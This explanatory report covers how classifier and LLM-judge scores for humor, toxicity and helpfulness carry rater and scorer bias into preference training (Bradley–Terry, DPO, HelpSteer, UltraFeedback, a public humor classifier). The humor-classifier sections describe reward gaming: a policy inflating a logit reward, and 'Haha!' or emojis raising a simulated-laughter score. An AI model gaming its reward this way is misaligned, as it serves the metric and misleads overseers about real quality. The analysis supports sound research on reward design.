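# How classifier-generated labels for subjective attributes carry bias into alignment training

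## How attribute scores are used to train a language model

Attribute scoring is a way of training a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, on separate qualities of its responses. An LLM first learns to predict text by training on a large body of writing. Developers then train it further on judgments about which responses are better. These judgments can be about the whole response or about a single quality, or attribute, such as humor, toxicity or helpfulness. Another model often makes the judgments, and the LLM learns that model's systematic errors.

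Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt. The model being trained (the "policy" in the technical literature) writes two replies. Reply A recommends cold water, salt and a wash, and ends "next time, drink the damn white." Reply B gives the same steps, warns against hot water, and leaves out the joke. A developer runs both replies through three scorers, each of which returns an attribute score between 0 and 1. The scores in this example are invented.

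| | Humor | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Reply B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The total weights humor at 30%, the absence of toxicity (one minus the toxicity score) at 30% and helpfulness at 40%. Reply A has the higher total, so the developer's program marks A as chosen and B as rejected. Two responses to one prompt, marked this way, are a preference pair. If the toxicity scorer is oversensitive to the word "damn" and gives reply A 0.70 instead of 0.10, A's total drops to 0.61 and B becomes the chosen reply. Training then steers the policy away from the joke, even though nobody decided that a mild swear word in a laundry tip was toxic.

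In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) combine scores for objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor into one reward by taking a weighted sum. They train directly on this reward, without using pairs. A line at the start of the prompt sets the weights, for instance "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead wrote the scores into the training prompts, so that the policy learned which responses go with which scores. They first rescaled the scores for each attribute to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A high rescaled humor score means that the scorer rated the response funnier than most others in the dataset, not necessarily that the response is funny.

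### Classifiers, reward models and LLM judges

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories and gives a probability for each. If a toxicity classifier returns 0.10, it estimates a 10% probability that the text is toxic. Developers usually train a classifier on examples that people have labeled.

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and training then adjusts the language model to raise that score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and train the whole model on preference pairs.

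An LLM judge needs no training of its own, because the developer simply prompts a general-purpose LLM for an evaluation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes two settings. In direct assessment, the judge gives one response an absolute score, and in pairwise comparison, it picks one of two responses to the same instruction. The prompt may include a rubric with criteria such as factual accuracy or clarity. Terminology varies, and Lambert treats the LLM judge as a type of reward model.

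Developers use machine labels mainly because they are cheap. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that labeling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a commercial human annotation service. The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a strong model costs under one cent. At those rates, 40,000 labels would cost at least $40,000 from people and less than $400 from a model.

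Human raters also cannot score responses fast enough for many training methods, in which the policy generates new responses at every step and each needs a score before the next step can begin. Human labels are still used, though. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback, expects larger operations to add human data later, and reports that companies often regard their human data as a major advantage.

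### Why humor, toxicity and helpfulness are subjective

If these attributes had plain right answers, checking a scorer would be simple. They do not, and competent raters disagree about all three.

*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analyzed more than 120,000 ratings from American annotators aged 18 to 70. Men and women, and younger and older people, were about equally good at telling whether a text was meant to be funny, but they differed on how funny it was and whether it was offensive. Men tended to give higher humor ratings and women higher offense ratings, and the oldest annotators were the most likely to say they did not get a joke. The average gender gap in humor ratings was small, with men giving the higher rating in about 53% of paired comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap in offense ratings could be large on particular jokes. Women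 gave one joke about blind children a mean offense rating of 2.2, compared with 0.17 from men, on a scale that ran up to 5.

Toxicity ratings depend partly on whether the rater belongs to the group a text is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts that each mention one of eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Half of the raters for each post belonged to the group mentioned and half did not. The two halves disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but they gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Asian people. Adjusting all outsiders' scores in the same way would therefore not reproduce the insiders' ratings. The posts were machine-generated, so the exact percentage may not apply to ordinary conversation.

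*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreement about which of two chatbot responses is better, the judgment closest to helpfulness. The researchers recovered the individual votes behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously published only combined labels. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or a prompt that could be read in several ways. Length was a factor in about four in ten. Errors in a response were a factor in only 14% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 24% of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, so annotators overlooking mistakes cannot explain most of the disagreement.

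How far disagreement follows group membership depends on the question. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chat models in conversation. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54.

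Other results suggest that demographics do not always explain disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences within every country over the values people wanted a response to reflect. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that race, gender, age and familiarity with LLMs did not explain who liked a human-like tone. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports similarly low agreement for a toxicity dataset (0.27) and a chatbot safety dataset (0.24), measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Using raters' demographics considerably improved predictions of the toxicity ratings but made little difference for the safety ratings. Low agreement is therefore a reason to check for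 group differences, but it is not evidence that they exist.

### From preferences to a reward

To train on preference pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

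P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The developer fits a reward model by adjusting it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, which means raising the score of each chosen response relative to the rejected one.

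The model gives each response a single score, r, for all raters. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.4, whether every rater was slightly unsure or the raters split into two firm camps. In practice, the fitted gap may not even reflect how close the vote was. In the *Diverging Preferences* experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models separated disputed pairs by margins similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

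### The training objective and its solution

Once there is a reward, whether from a reward model or from a weighted sum of attribute scores, training looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from where it began. Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the policy, x for a prompt and y for a response. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's, and β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only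 a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write laundry reply A, with a total of 0.79, or reply B, with 0.64. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy writes reply A about 4.3 times as often as reply B. With β at 0.05, the ratio is over 18. A modest difference in score can thus become a large difference in behavior, even when part of the score difference is a scorer's mistake.

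Real training only approximates this solution. The classic method is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly samples responses from the policy, assigns them rewards and adjusts the policy's probabilities based on those rewards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. If the ideal policy is the starting model reweighted by reward, then the reward of a response can be recovered from how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can train directly on preference pairs, making each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The training update is strongest where the policy's current ranking contradicts the label.

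The equivalence between the two routes depends on the Bradley–Terry model. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note the known problem that DPO may overfit the pairs and in effect ignore the penalty when preferences are nearly deterministic. Comparing two fixed classifier scores produces such preferences, because the same two responses are always ranked in the same order.

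### Label noise and label bias

Scorers make two kinds of error, noise and bias. A teacher marking essays late in the evening loses concentration and gives some a mark too many or too few, whoever wrote them, which is noise. The same teacher may also take a mark off for untidy handwriting without meaning to. This is bias, because the error goes in the same direction for one kind of essay. Over a year of essays, the noise roughly cancels out but the handwriting penalty remains, so pupils who want better marks will soon work on their handwriting.

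Label noise consists of errors that do not depend on features of the text or its author, while label bias consists of errors that lean in one direction for some kind of text, such as text in a dialect. Xia and colleagues define label bias formally for AI judges. They compare the probability that a human evaluator would choose the first of two responses with the probability that the AI evaluator would, and the AI labels are biased wherever the two differ.

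That definition requires choosing which humans to compare against. When insiders and outsiders disagree about a post, a classifier can be unbiased relative to one group and biased relative to the other. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. This is useful for planning a project, but human data is low in bias only relative to the people who did the rating. A toxicity classifier trained mostly on outsiders' ratings will learn the outsiders' bias, even if each of them rated carefully.

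An error of this kind can pass through several steps before it reaches a user. People annotate texts, and a developer fits a scorer to the annotations or prompts an LLM trained on similar ones to do the scoring. The scorer labels the policy's responses, and a program turns the labels into preference pairs or rewards. Training then shifts the policy toward the kinds of responses that are preferred in the pairs or receive higher rewards.

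## How classifiers and LLM judges label preference data

A developer who wants attribute scores can train a predictor on a limited set of human ratings, download existing scorers, or prompt an LLM judge. In each case, models assign most of the labels, but people still decide which qualities to score, what counts as a high score, and how large a difference between two responses must be to matter.

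### Training a predictor on human ratings

SteerLM, a method NVIDIA introduced in 2023, starts with human ratings and adds machine-generated ones. It is now mainly of historical interest, although *Steerable by Design* (2026) still used a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels as a comparison method. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the ratings and the training in detail.

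Datasets that record only which response people preferred can teach a model that longer answers are better, so the team asked for separate ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how much expertise it would take to write the response) and verbosity. The team gathered 10,459 prompts, about half from the annotation company Scale AI and the rest from templates, and had an NVIDIA model write four responses to each. About 200 annotators in the United States, who had passed a test on 35 sample responses, rated each response on its own from 0 to 4 on every attribute. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

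Wang and colleagues added data from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project whose ratings cover quality, humor, toxicity and creativity, and trained one predictor on both datasets. The predictor was a version of the language model Llama 2 with a numerical output for each of the nine labels. It scored the OpenAssistant conversations, which became the policy's training data. Every conversation therefore had a verbosity score, although no person had rated its verbosity. The scores on a single response also reflected different people's judgments, with the humor score reflecting what OpenAssistant's volunteers found funny and the helpfulness score reflecting the judgment of NVIDIA's paid annotators.

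The team put the nine values into the prompt and trained the policy to reproduce the response that went with them. This requires no preference pairs, and poor responses stay in the training set as examples of low values.

A person or a default setting chooses which attribute values to request from the finished model. Wang and colleagues normally requested 4 for every attribute except creativity, humor and toxicity, which they set to 0. They considered humor and creativity inessential to helpfulness, and possibly counterproductive in formal business settings. In the OpenAssistant ratings, humor correlated slightly negatively with quality (−0.10). With humor set to 0, the policy imitates responses that the predictor scored as having no humor. If the predictor wrongly scored a warm tone as humor, this setting would make the policy colder as well as less funny.

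### What later HelpSteer releases changed

The original HelpSteer had one annotator rate each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three, and added two more when the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. It used about 1,000 annotators and cut the responses per prompt from four to two. Each annotator rated both responses, one after the other.

Agreement between annotators was low at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed most for each response, which raised kappa for helpfulness to 0.71. It then dropped samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.79. In total, the team did not use about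 half of the annotations.

Some of this improvement came from better instructions, but some came from removing disagreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can disagree because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding. A filter based on the size of a disagreement cannot distinguish these causes, so it may remove a minority's considered judgments along with careless ratings.

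The HelpSteer2 reward model scored only the five HelpSteer attributes, without humor, toxicity or creativity. Later that year, the same group added direct comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators compared the two responses on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction and gave reasons for their choice. They could also mark both responses as invalid. In early experiments, the researchers had tried deriving preferences from the differences between ratings, but the resulting reward models were weaker. A five-point scale hides some preferences, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

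The extra attributes did not improve the reward model either. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model favors the better of two responses, a version that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0 and the version that predicted all five attributes scored 92.4. The difference is small, but it gave developers who only needed a good overall ranking little reason to pay for five ratings.

The next release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), dropped attribute ratings and recorded a single overall preference for each of its 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 annotators contributed. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed software engineering experience. Annotators could search the internet but could not use LLM tools. The dataset covers far more languages and subjects than the first HelpSteer, but a developer who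 wants humor or toxicity scores has to get them elsewhere.

### Using public scorers

Rewards-in-Context, a method by Yang and colleagues, writes scores into the training prompt. The scores come from models that anyone can download. For their chatbot experiments, the researchers used two reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, and a classifier that separates humorous from non-humorous text. They ran these on HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 prompts with responses. People had already marked which responses they preferred, but the researchers labeled the responses with the models' scores instead.

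Different scorers use different scales, so the next step is to rescale each one:

rescaled score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Yang and colleagues standardized the scores for each attribute, so a score of 1.0 means one standard deviation above average. Suppose humor scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, while helpfulness scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. A humor score of 0.80 and a helpfulness score of 3.0 would both become 1.0. Yang and colleagues then rounded the standardized scores to one decimal place, put them in the prompt after a marker for each attribute, and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to reproduce the response. Low-scoring responses stay in the data, as in SteerLM.

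The method can then add responses that the policy generates. A program sets the target score to the maximum for every attribute except one, which gets a random target, and the policy writes responses to match. The scorers rate these responses, and a filter keeps any that reach the cutoff on at least one attribute, however low their other scores are. The researchers set each cutoff at the 70th percentile. If 30% of responses cleared each cutoff and the scores were independent, 51% would pass with two attributes and 66% with three. If one scorer wrongly gives some kind of text a high score, that text can therefore pass even when the other scorers rate it low. Yang and colleagues used this stage when they trained for harmlessness and helpfulness, but not in their humor experiments, where they found training on the existing responses sufficient.

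In use, the developer or user assigns each attribute a weight, and a formula converts the weights into the scores requested in the prompt. An attribute with at least an equal share of the weight gets the maximum requested score, about 4 on the rescaled range of roughly −4 to 4, and one with a smaller share gets a lower requested score. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness and 30% on humor, the requested scores would be about 4 for helpfulness and about 0.8 for humor.

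Weighted-sum reinforcement learning can use the same scorers. The developer sets a weight for each one before training and adds up the weighted scores. If helpfulness scores vary ten times as much as humor scores, giving both a weight of 0.5 makes helpfulness about ten times as influential. Rescaling the scores first removes this accidental weighting, but it also changes how much each scorer's errors count.

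Reinforcement learning requires another training run for each new set of weights. Yang and colleagues needed 1,477 GPU hours to train for five sets this way. Rewards-in-Context took 54 GPU hours without its filtering stage and 153 with two rounds of filtering, and a user could then change the weights without retraining.

A mistaken score also affects the two approaches differently. Under reinforcement learning, the policy learns to produce more of whatever the scorers overrate. In Rewards-in-Context, the policy learns to associate humor scores with the text that received them, so a user who requests a high humor score gets more of the kind of text that the classifier wrongly labeled as funny.

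Yang and colleagues evaluated the trained models by running the same scorers on their responses. This shows whether the models learned to produce the requested scores, but it cannot reveal an error in the scorers, because text that exploits the error would also get a high score.

### Asking an LLM judge

HelpSteer (2023) avoided LLM judges, citing the difficulty of trusting labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 without human validation and concern about terms of use that forbid using its output to develop competing models. Other researchers accepted those risks to label data at scale.

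Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers chose these four aspects and gave GPT-4 a written description of what each score meant. They gave it all four responses together, so that it would apply the same standard to each, and required a reason for every score. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it sometimes rated its own responses.

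Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on the average of the four aspect scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4. The two performed about equally well on three of four human preference datasets. On the fourth, the averaged-score model chose the response people preferred 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the overall-score model. Scoring aspects separately may have made the judgments more precise. But GPT-4 scored all four responses together for each aspect and only one response at a time for the overall score, so the advantage may have come from that difference instead.

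The researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with those of three students on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among win, tie and loss. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, between 55% and 58% of the time. These results support using GPT-4 for overall comparisons, at least if these students are the standard. They do not test the aspect scores, because the students only judged which response was better. Cui and colleagues warn that LLM judges can favor responses for their position, length or style.

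### From scores to preference pairs

UltraFeedback contains four scored responses per instruction, which developers must turn into pairs before using them for DPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs. They usually take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) still applies this rule to UltraFeedback and OpenAssistant. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so the rule has to use both, and their scores may be close.

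A wide score gap makes it more likely that the chosen response is better, but the two responses will usually differ in other ways too. In one experiment in *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) took responses from two models and always marked the stronger model's response as chosen. The stronger model used more emojis, and this difference carried over into the output of the policies they trained. Their alternative rule selects pairs with a large score gap but few other differences.

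For LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese language models, the developers chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge for building preference pairs (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-jp-4*). The project uses only models with open-source licenses to build its training data, which ruled out the proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama.

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had influenced the policy before the developers built any preference pairs. For the earlier fine-tuning stage, it wrote most of the example answers and the reasoning that led to them. It then rated these examples from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers trained the policy only on those that scored 5 on all five criteria.

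For the preference stage, the fine-tuned policy wrote four responses to each prompt. The judge gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 10, based on its usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. A program paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and kept the pair only if the higher score was above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2. The following scores are invented to show how the rules work.

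| Scores of the four responses | Result |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 5 | The 9 is chosen and the 5 is rejected |
| 8, 8, 8, 7 | No pair, because the gap is only 1 |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | No pair, because the best score is not above 6 |
| 9, 9, 5, 5 | One of the 9s is chosen, with up to two pairs, one for each 5 |

For prompts from a separate safety dataset, the judge scored responses from 1 to 5 for safety instead of helpfulness, and a pair needed a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1 between its scores. The final data had 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one, and less than 1% were safety pairs.

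To reduce length bias, Liu and colleagues told the judge not to penalize differences in the length of the reasoning, and they discarded any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This limit removes the pairs that differ most in length, but a judge that prefers longer answers could still choose responses that are 40% longer across thousands of prompts.

### Where a scorer's bias can enter

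| | Attribute prediction | Public scorers | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A predictor trained on human ratings | Reward models and classifiers that others trained | A general-purpose LLM with written instructions |
| Form of label | A value for each attribute, placed in the prompt | Rescaled scores, placed in the prompt or added into a reward | Scores, averaged or turned into preference pairs |
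| Human involvement | Choosing attributes, rating responses, setting the requested values | Choosing scorers, cutoffs and weights | Choosing the judge, writing its instructions, setting limits on scores and length |
| Where bias can enter | The raters' judgments, the predictor's errors on new text, the requested values | The scorers' original training data, their use on unfamiliar text, rescaling, weights and filters | The judge's own preferences, the wording of its instructions, the selection of pairs |

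The effect of a labeling error depends on the form of the label. If a SteerLM predictor overrated the toxicity of the laundry reply that ends "drink the damn white", the reply would stay in the training data with a high toxicity value, and the policy would avoid that style when someone requested a toxicity of 0. If the toxicity score were instead combined with other scores in a weighted sum, the same error would lower the reply's reward for every user.

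Under the LLM-jp-4 rules, an ordinary prompt gets no toxicity score, so a judge biased against the swear word could penalize it only by lowering the reply's helpfulness score. Suppose the reply deserved a 9 and the other three scored 8, 8 and 7. With a 9, it would be chosen and paired with the 7. If the swear word lowered its score to 6, it would be rejected and paired with one of the 8s. Both pairs would pass the filter, and the second would look like an ordinary judgment that the laundry advice was less helpful.

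## What a humor classifier measures

Yang et al. and Lee et al. both took their humor scores from humor-no-humor, a small public classifier that M. Dhiab released in 2023 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Dhiab published almost nothing about its training data, but at least four other papers have used the classifier, so it has in effect defined humor for a line of research.

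### A high score on an undescribed dataset

Hugging Face's short model card, *humor-no-humor*, describes a classifier fine-tuned on "a joke/no-joke dataset" from DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.9537 on its evaluation data. F1 combines the share of jokes that a classifier finds with the share of its "joke" labels that are correct. If both were 95%, the classifier would miss 5 of every 100 jokes, and 5 of every 100 texts it labeled as jokes would not be jokes.

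The card's sections on training data, intended uses and limitations contain only the words "More information needed". According to the training log, each pass through the data took 1,677 steps with 16 texts per step, so the dataset had about 26,800 texts. The card has no information about where the texts came from, who decided which ones were jokes, how long they were, or what the non-jokes were.

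The significance of the 0.95 score depends on the non-jokes, which the description "joke/no-joke" does not specify. If they were news headlines, the classifier could reach 0.95 by recognizing the style of a headline. If they were the same jokes with the punchlines replaced by something dull, 0.95 would be much more impressive.

### From joke detector to training objective

In 2024, Yang and colleagues used the classifier as a reward alongside helpfulness, and also alongside helpfulness and harmlessness together. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) paired it with a harmlessness scorer on the same dataset. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to raise its humor score while writing longer responses. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*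 (2025) used the classifier on three sets of prompts. Lee and colleagues were still training on it in October 2026.

Some of these papers credit the classifier with more than its model card supports. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* says the classifier gives higher rewards to "funnier outputs". The *Hierarchical Experts* paper lists the classifier's F1 of 0.95 next to an accuracy of nearly 0.8 for the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models. These scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that humor is the most reliably measured of the three. The two reward models had to predict which response people preferred, which people often disagree about, while the humor classifier only had to separate jokes from other text.

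Developers also have to turn the classifier's output into a reward. Internally, the classifier gives each of its two classes an unbounded number called a logit, and the probability of humor depends on the gap between them:

P(humor) = sigmoid(humor logit − non-humor logit)

Lee and colleagues use the humor logit itself as the reward. Suppose the non-humor logit stays at 0 while the humor logit rises from 3 to 6. The probability of humor rises only from 95% to 99.8%, but the reward doubles. The policy can therefore keep increasing its reward by making its replies look more like jokes, even when the probability is already close to 100%.

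Neither the logit nor the probability measures how funny a text is. A knock-knock joke that everyone has heard is unmistakably a joke, so it could easily score higher than a dry remark that makes the reader laugh.

### Brief, casual replies

Lee and colleagues describe humor in their main text as the objective that rewards wit and levity. They are more specific in the appendix, where they write that because the reward is the classifier's humor logit, the objective "rewards brief, casual replies over long expository ones."

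The researchers' instructions to the policy match the appendix. The prompt defines humor as keeping the reply "brief and casual", with quick clarifying questions or "light, playful asides", so a reply can fit the definition without containing a joke. When the researchers removed the definitions from the prompt, the trade-offs the policy could reach got worse, especially between humor and helpfulness. This suggests that the definitions describe what the scorers reward, but the experiment removed both objectives' definitions together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the humor definition.

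Lee and colleagues also compared how the humor and helpfulness scorers ranked the same responses, which came from a model trained for neither objective. The two scorers put a pair of responses in the same order only 38% of the time on HH-RLHF and 36% on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful questions. Two unrelated scorers would agree about 50% of the time. The helpfulness scorer rates thorough, detailed answers higher, so this pattern could arise if the humor scorer rates short answers higher, or if there is a real tension between joking and explaining.

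Length probably doesn't fully explain the humor score. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment* rewarded GPT-2 XL for both humor and length. A standard weighted-sum method made the responses longer without significantly improving the humor score, but the paper's own method raised both, so longer text can also score well. A cleaner test would be to add plain sentences to a reply without changing its jokes and see whether the score drops. Lee and colleagues do not report such a test.

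Sample replies show more clearly what scores highly. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes two replies written with all the weight on humor, whereas the examples in Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues are about harmlessness and helpfulness. The researchers used smaller reward models to adjust the main model's choice of words as it generated each reply, rather than fine-tuning it, and scored the results with humor-no-humor.

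The conversation was about music classes for babies, and the user had just said that repeating songs is good to some extent. With all the weight on helpfulness, both methods produced serious advice about exposing babies to music. With all the weight on humor, one method's reply had emojis, a "Haha!" and the line "it's not like I'm a music expert or anything!" The other's included "90s, 80s, whatever. 20s? You got lucky there!" Both replies scored about 1.0 for humor.

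The first reply is at least friendly. The second is hard to connect to baby music classes, and the joke is unclear. Two replies don't establish how the classifier generally behaves, but these suggest that a chatty reply can get a near-perfect score with very little humor.

### Two gaps between detecting jokes and judging replies

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. An airport's only restaurant can count its customers accurately, but the count is a poor measure of how good the food is. Similarly, the F1 of 0.95 is evidence only that humor-no-humor reproduces the labels in its own dataset. Using the classifier to train an assistant requires two further assumptions.

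Recognizing a joke is a different task from judging how funny it is, although using a humor classifier's score as a measure of funniness treats them as the same. In Meaney and colleagues' ratings, groups that recognized jokes about equally well still differed on how funny the jokes were. A joke/no-joke label records only whether a text is a joke, which people mostly agree on, and omits how funny they find it. Even a perfect version of the classifier would therefore give each text one score for all audiences, and that score would not measure how funny any of them found it.

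*Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) treats humor as something that happens between a teller and a receiver. It proposes recording the conversation so far, the attempt at humor, whether the receiver found it funny, the receiver's explanation, and how the teller recovers if the joke fails. According to the paper, many existing datasets include the reaction, but none include the explanation. A joke/no-joke label includes neither. In the laundry example, the humor of "next time, drink the damn white" depends on the user having spilled red wine and on the user's mood. Somebody who has just stained a borrowed wedding dress may not enjoy it.

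Even a perfect joke detector would classify the offensive joke about blind children in Meaney and colleagues' data as a joke, and training would reward the policy for writing others like it. A harmlessness scorer might counteract this, but Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both ran experiments with humor and helpfulness as the only objectives.

The other assumption is that the classifier works as well on an assistant's replies as on the texts it was trained on. Many jokes are only a line or two long. In their evaluations, Yang et al. and Lee et al. let the policy write up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A funny reply of that length may contain five sentences of advice and one joke, but the classifier gives the whole reply a single score.

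If the jokes in Dhiab's dataset were shorter than the non-jokes, the classifier could also have learned to treat shortness as a sign of humor. This is a guess, since the card gives no text lengths, but it would explain Lee and colleagues' finding that the objective favors brief replies.

### Trying to build a better humor score

A developer could try to close both gaps with better labels or a more realistic test. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried several alternatives while training a model to be good-humored in ordinary conversations, such as one with a partner while sorting a supply closet. Larson did not test humor-no-humor, but the experiments show how hard the problem is.

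One idea was to reward replies that were surprising but still made sense. The automated test compared each reply with a predictable continuation of the conversation and with one that contained a twist. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled. A separate fluency check could catch the nonsense, but the combined test also rejected some of the witty replies, and Larson abandoned it.

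In the method Larson adopted, an LLM plays the other person in the conversation, and the humor score depends on the probability that its next message will begin with laughter. The score was easy to manipulate. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised the log probability of laughter by 6.36 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by nearly 600. Adding "Okay." had almost no effect. Laughter from the other person earlier in the conversation also raised the score, so the policy got credit for it.

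Larson responded by removing laughter from both speakers' messages before scoring them. This eliminated the advantage of "lol" and "Haha!", but "xD" and three emojis still raised the score considerably. The trained policy showed no sign of exploiting them. Removing laughter may also remove part of what makes a reply funny to people, but Larson did not test this.

Larson also trained a scorer on people's ratings of how funny captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest were. These ratings measure funniness much more directly than joke/no-joke labels do. The scorer learned to rank captions from contests it had not seen, but its rankings of conversational replies correlated negatively with the simulated audience's.

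The simulated audience could be wrong rather than the caption scorer. When Larson compared pairs of replies and preferred one, Larson sided with the simulated audience more often. In the remaining pairs, neither reply was funny. This was also only one person's judgment of repetitive office conversations. Larson did not use the caption scorer for training, because its success with captions did not show that it could judge conversation, even though it had learned from human ratings. A classifier trained on joke/no-joke labels needs at least as much evidence before anyone relies on it for the same job.

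The final training run raised a combined score, which also covered staying on topic and avoiding repetition, from 0.65 to 0.74. The humor component rose by only 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set beforehand. Larson concludes that the results do not show that people would find the trained model funnier.

Other papers also report combined scores that can hide a lack of progress on humor. *Hierarchical Experts* uses GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with the original ones for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. This is a useful check because GPT-4 is not the scorer used in training. But the paper reports only the average of the three win rates, so a method could do well without making responses any funnier.

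### When humor is only a test case

Researchers who use humor-no-humor can reasonably defend their choice. Most of them study how to balance several rewards, and humor is a convenient third one. Lee and colleagues define each objective as whatever its scorer measures, and they use the same scorers for every method they compare. On this view, the reward need not correspond to anything people value. Yang and colleagues also trained an image generator to make pictures that compress into small files, which fairly tested their method whether or not anyone wanted smaller files.

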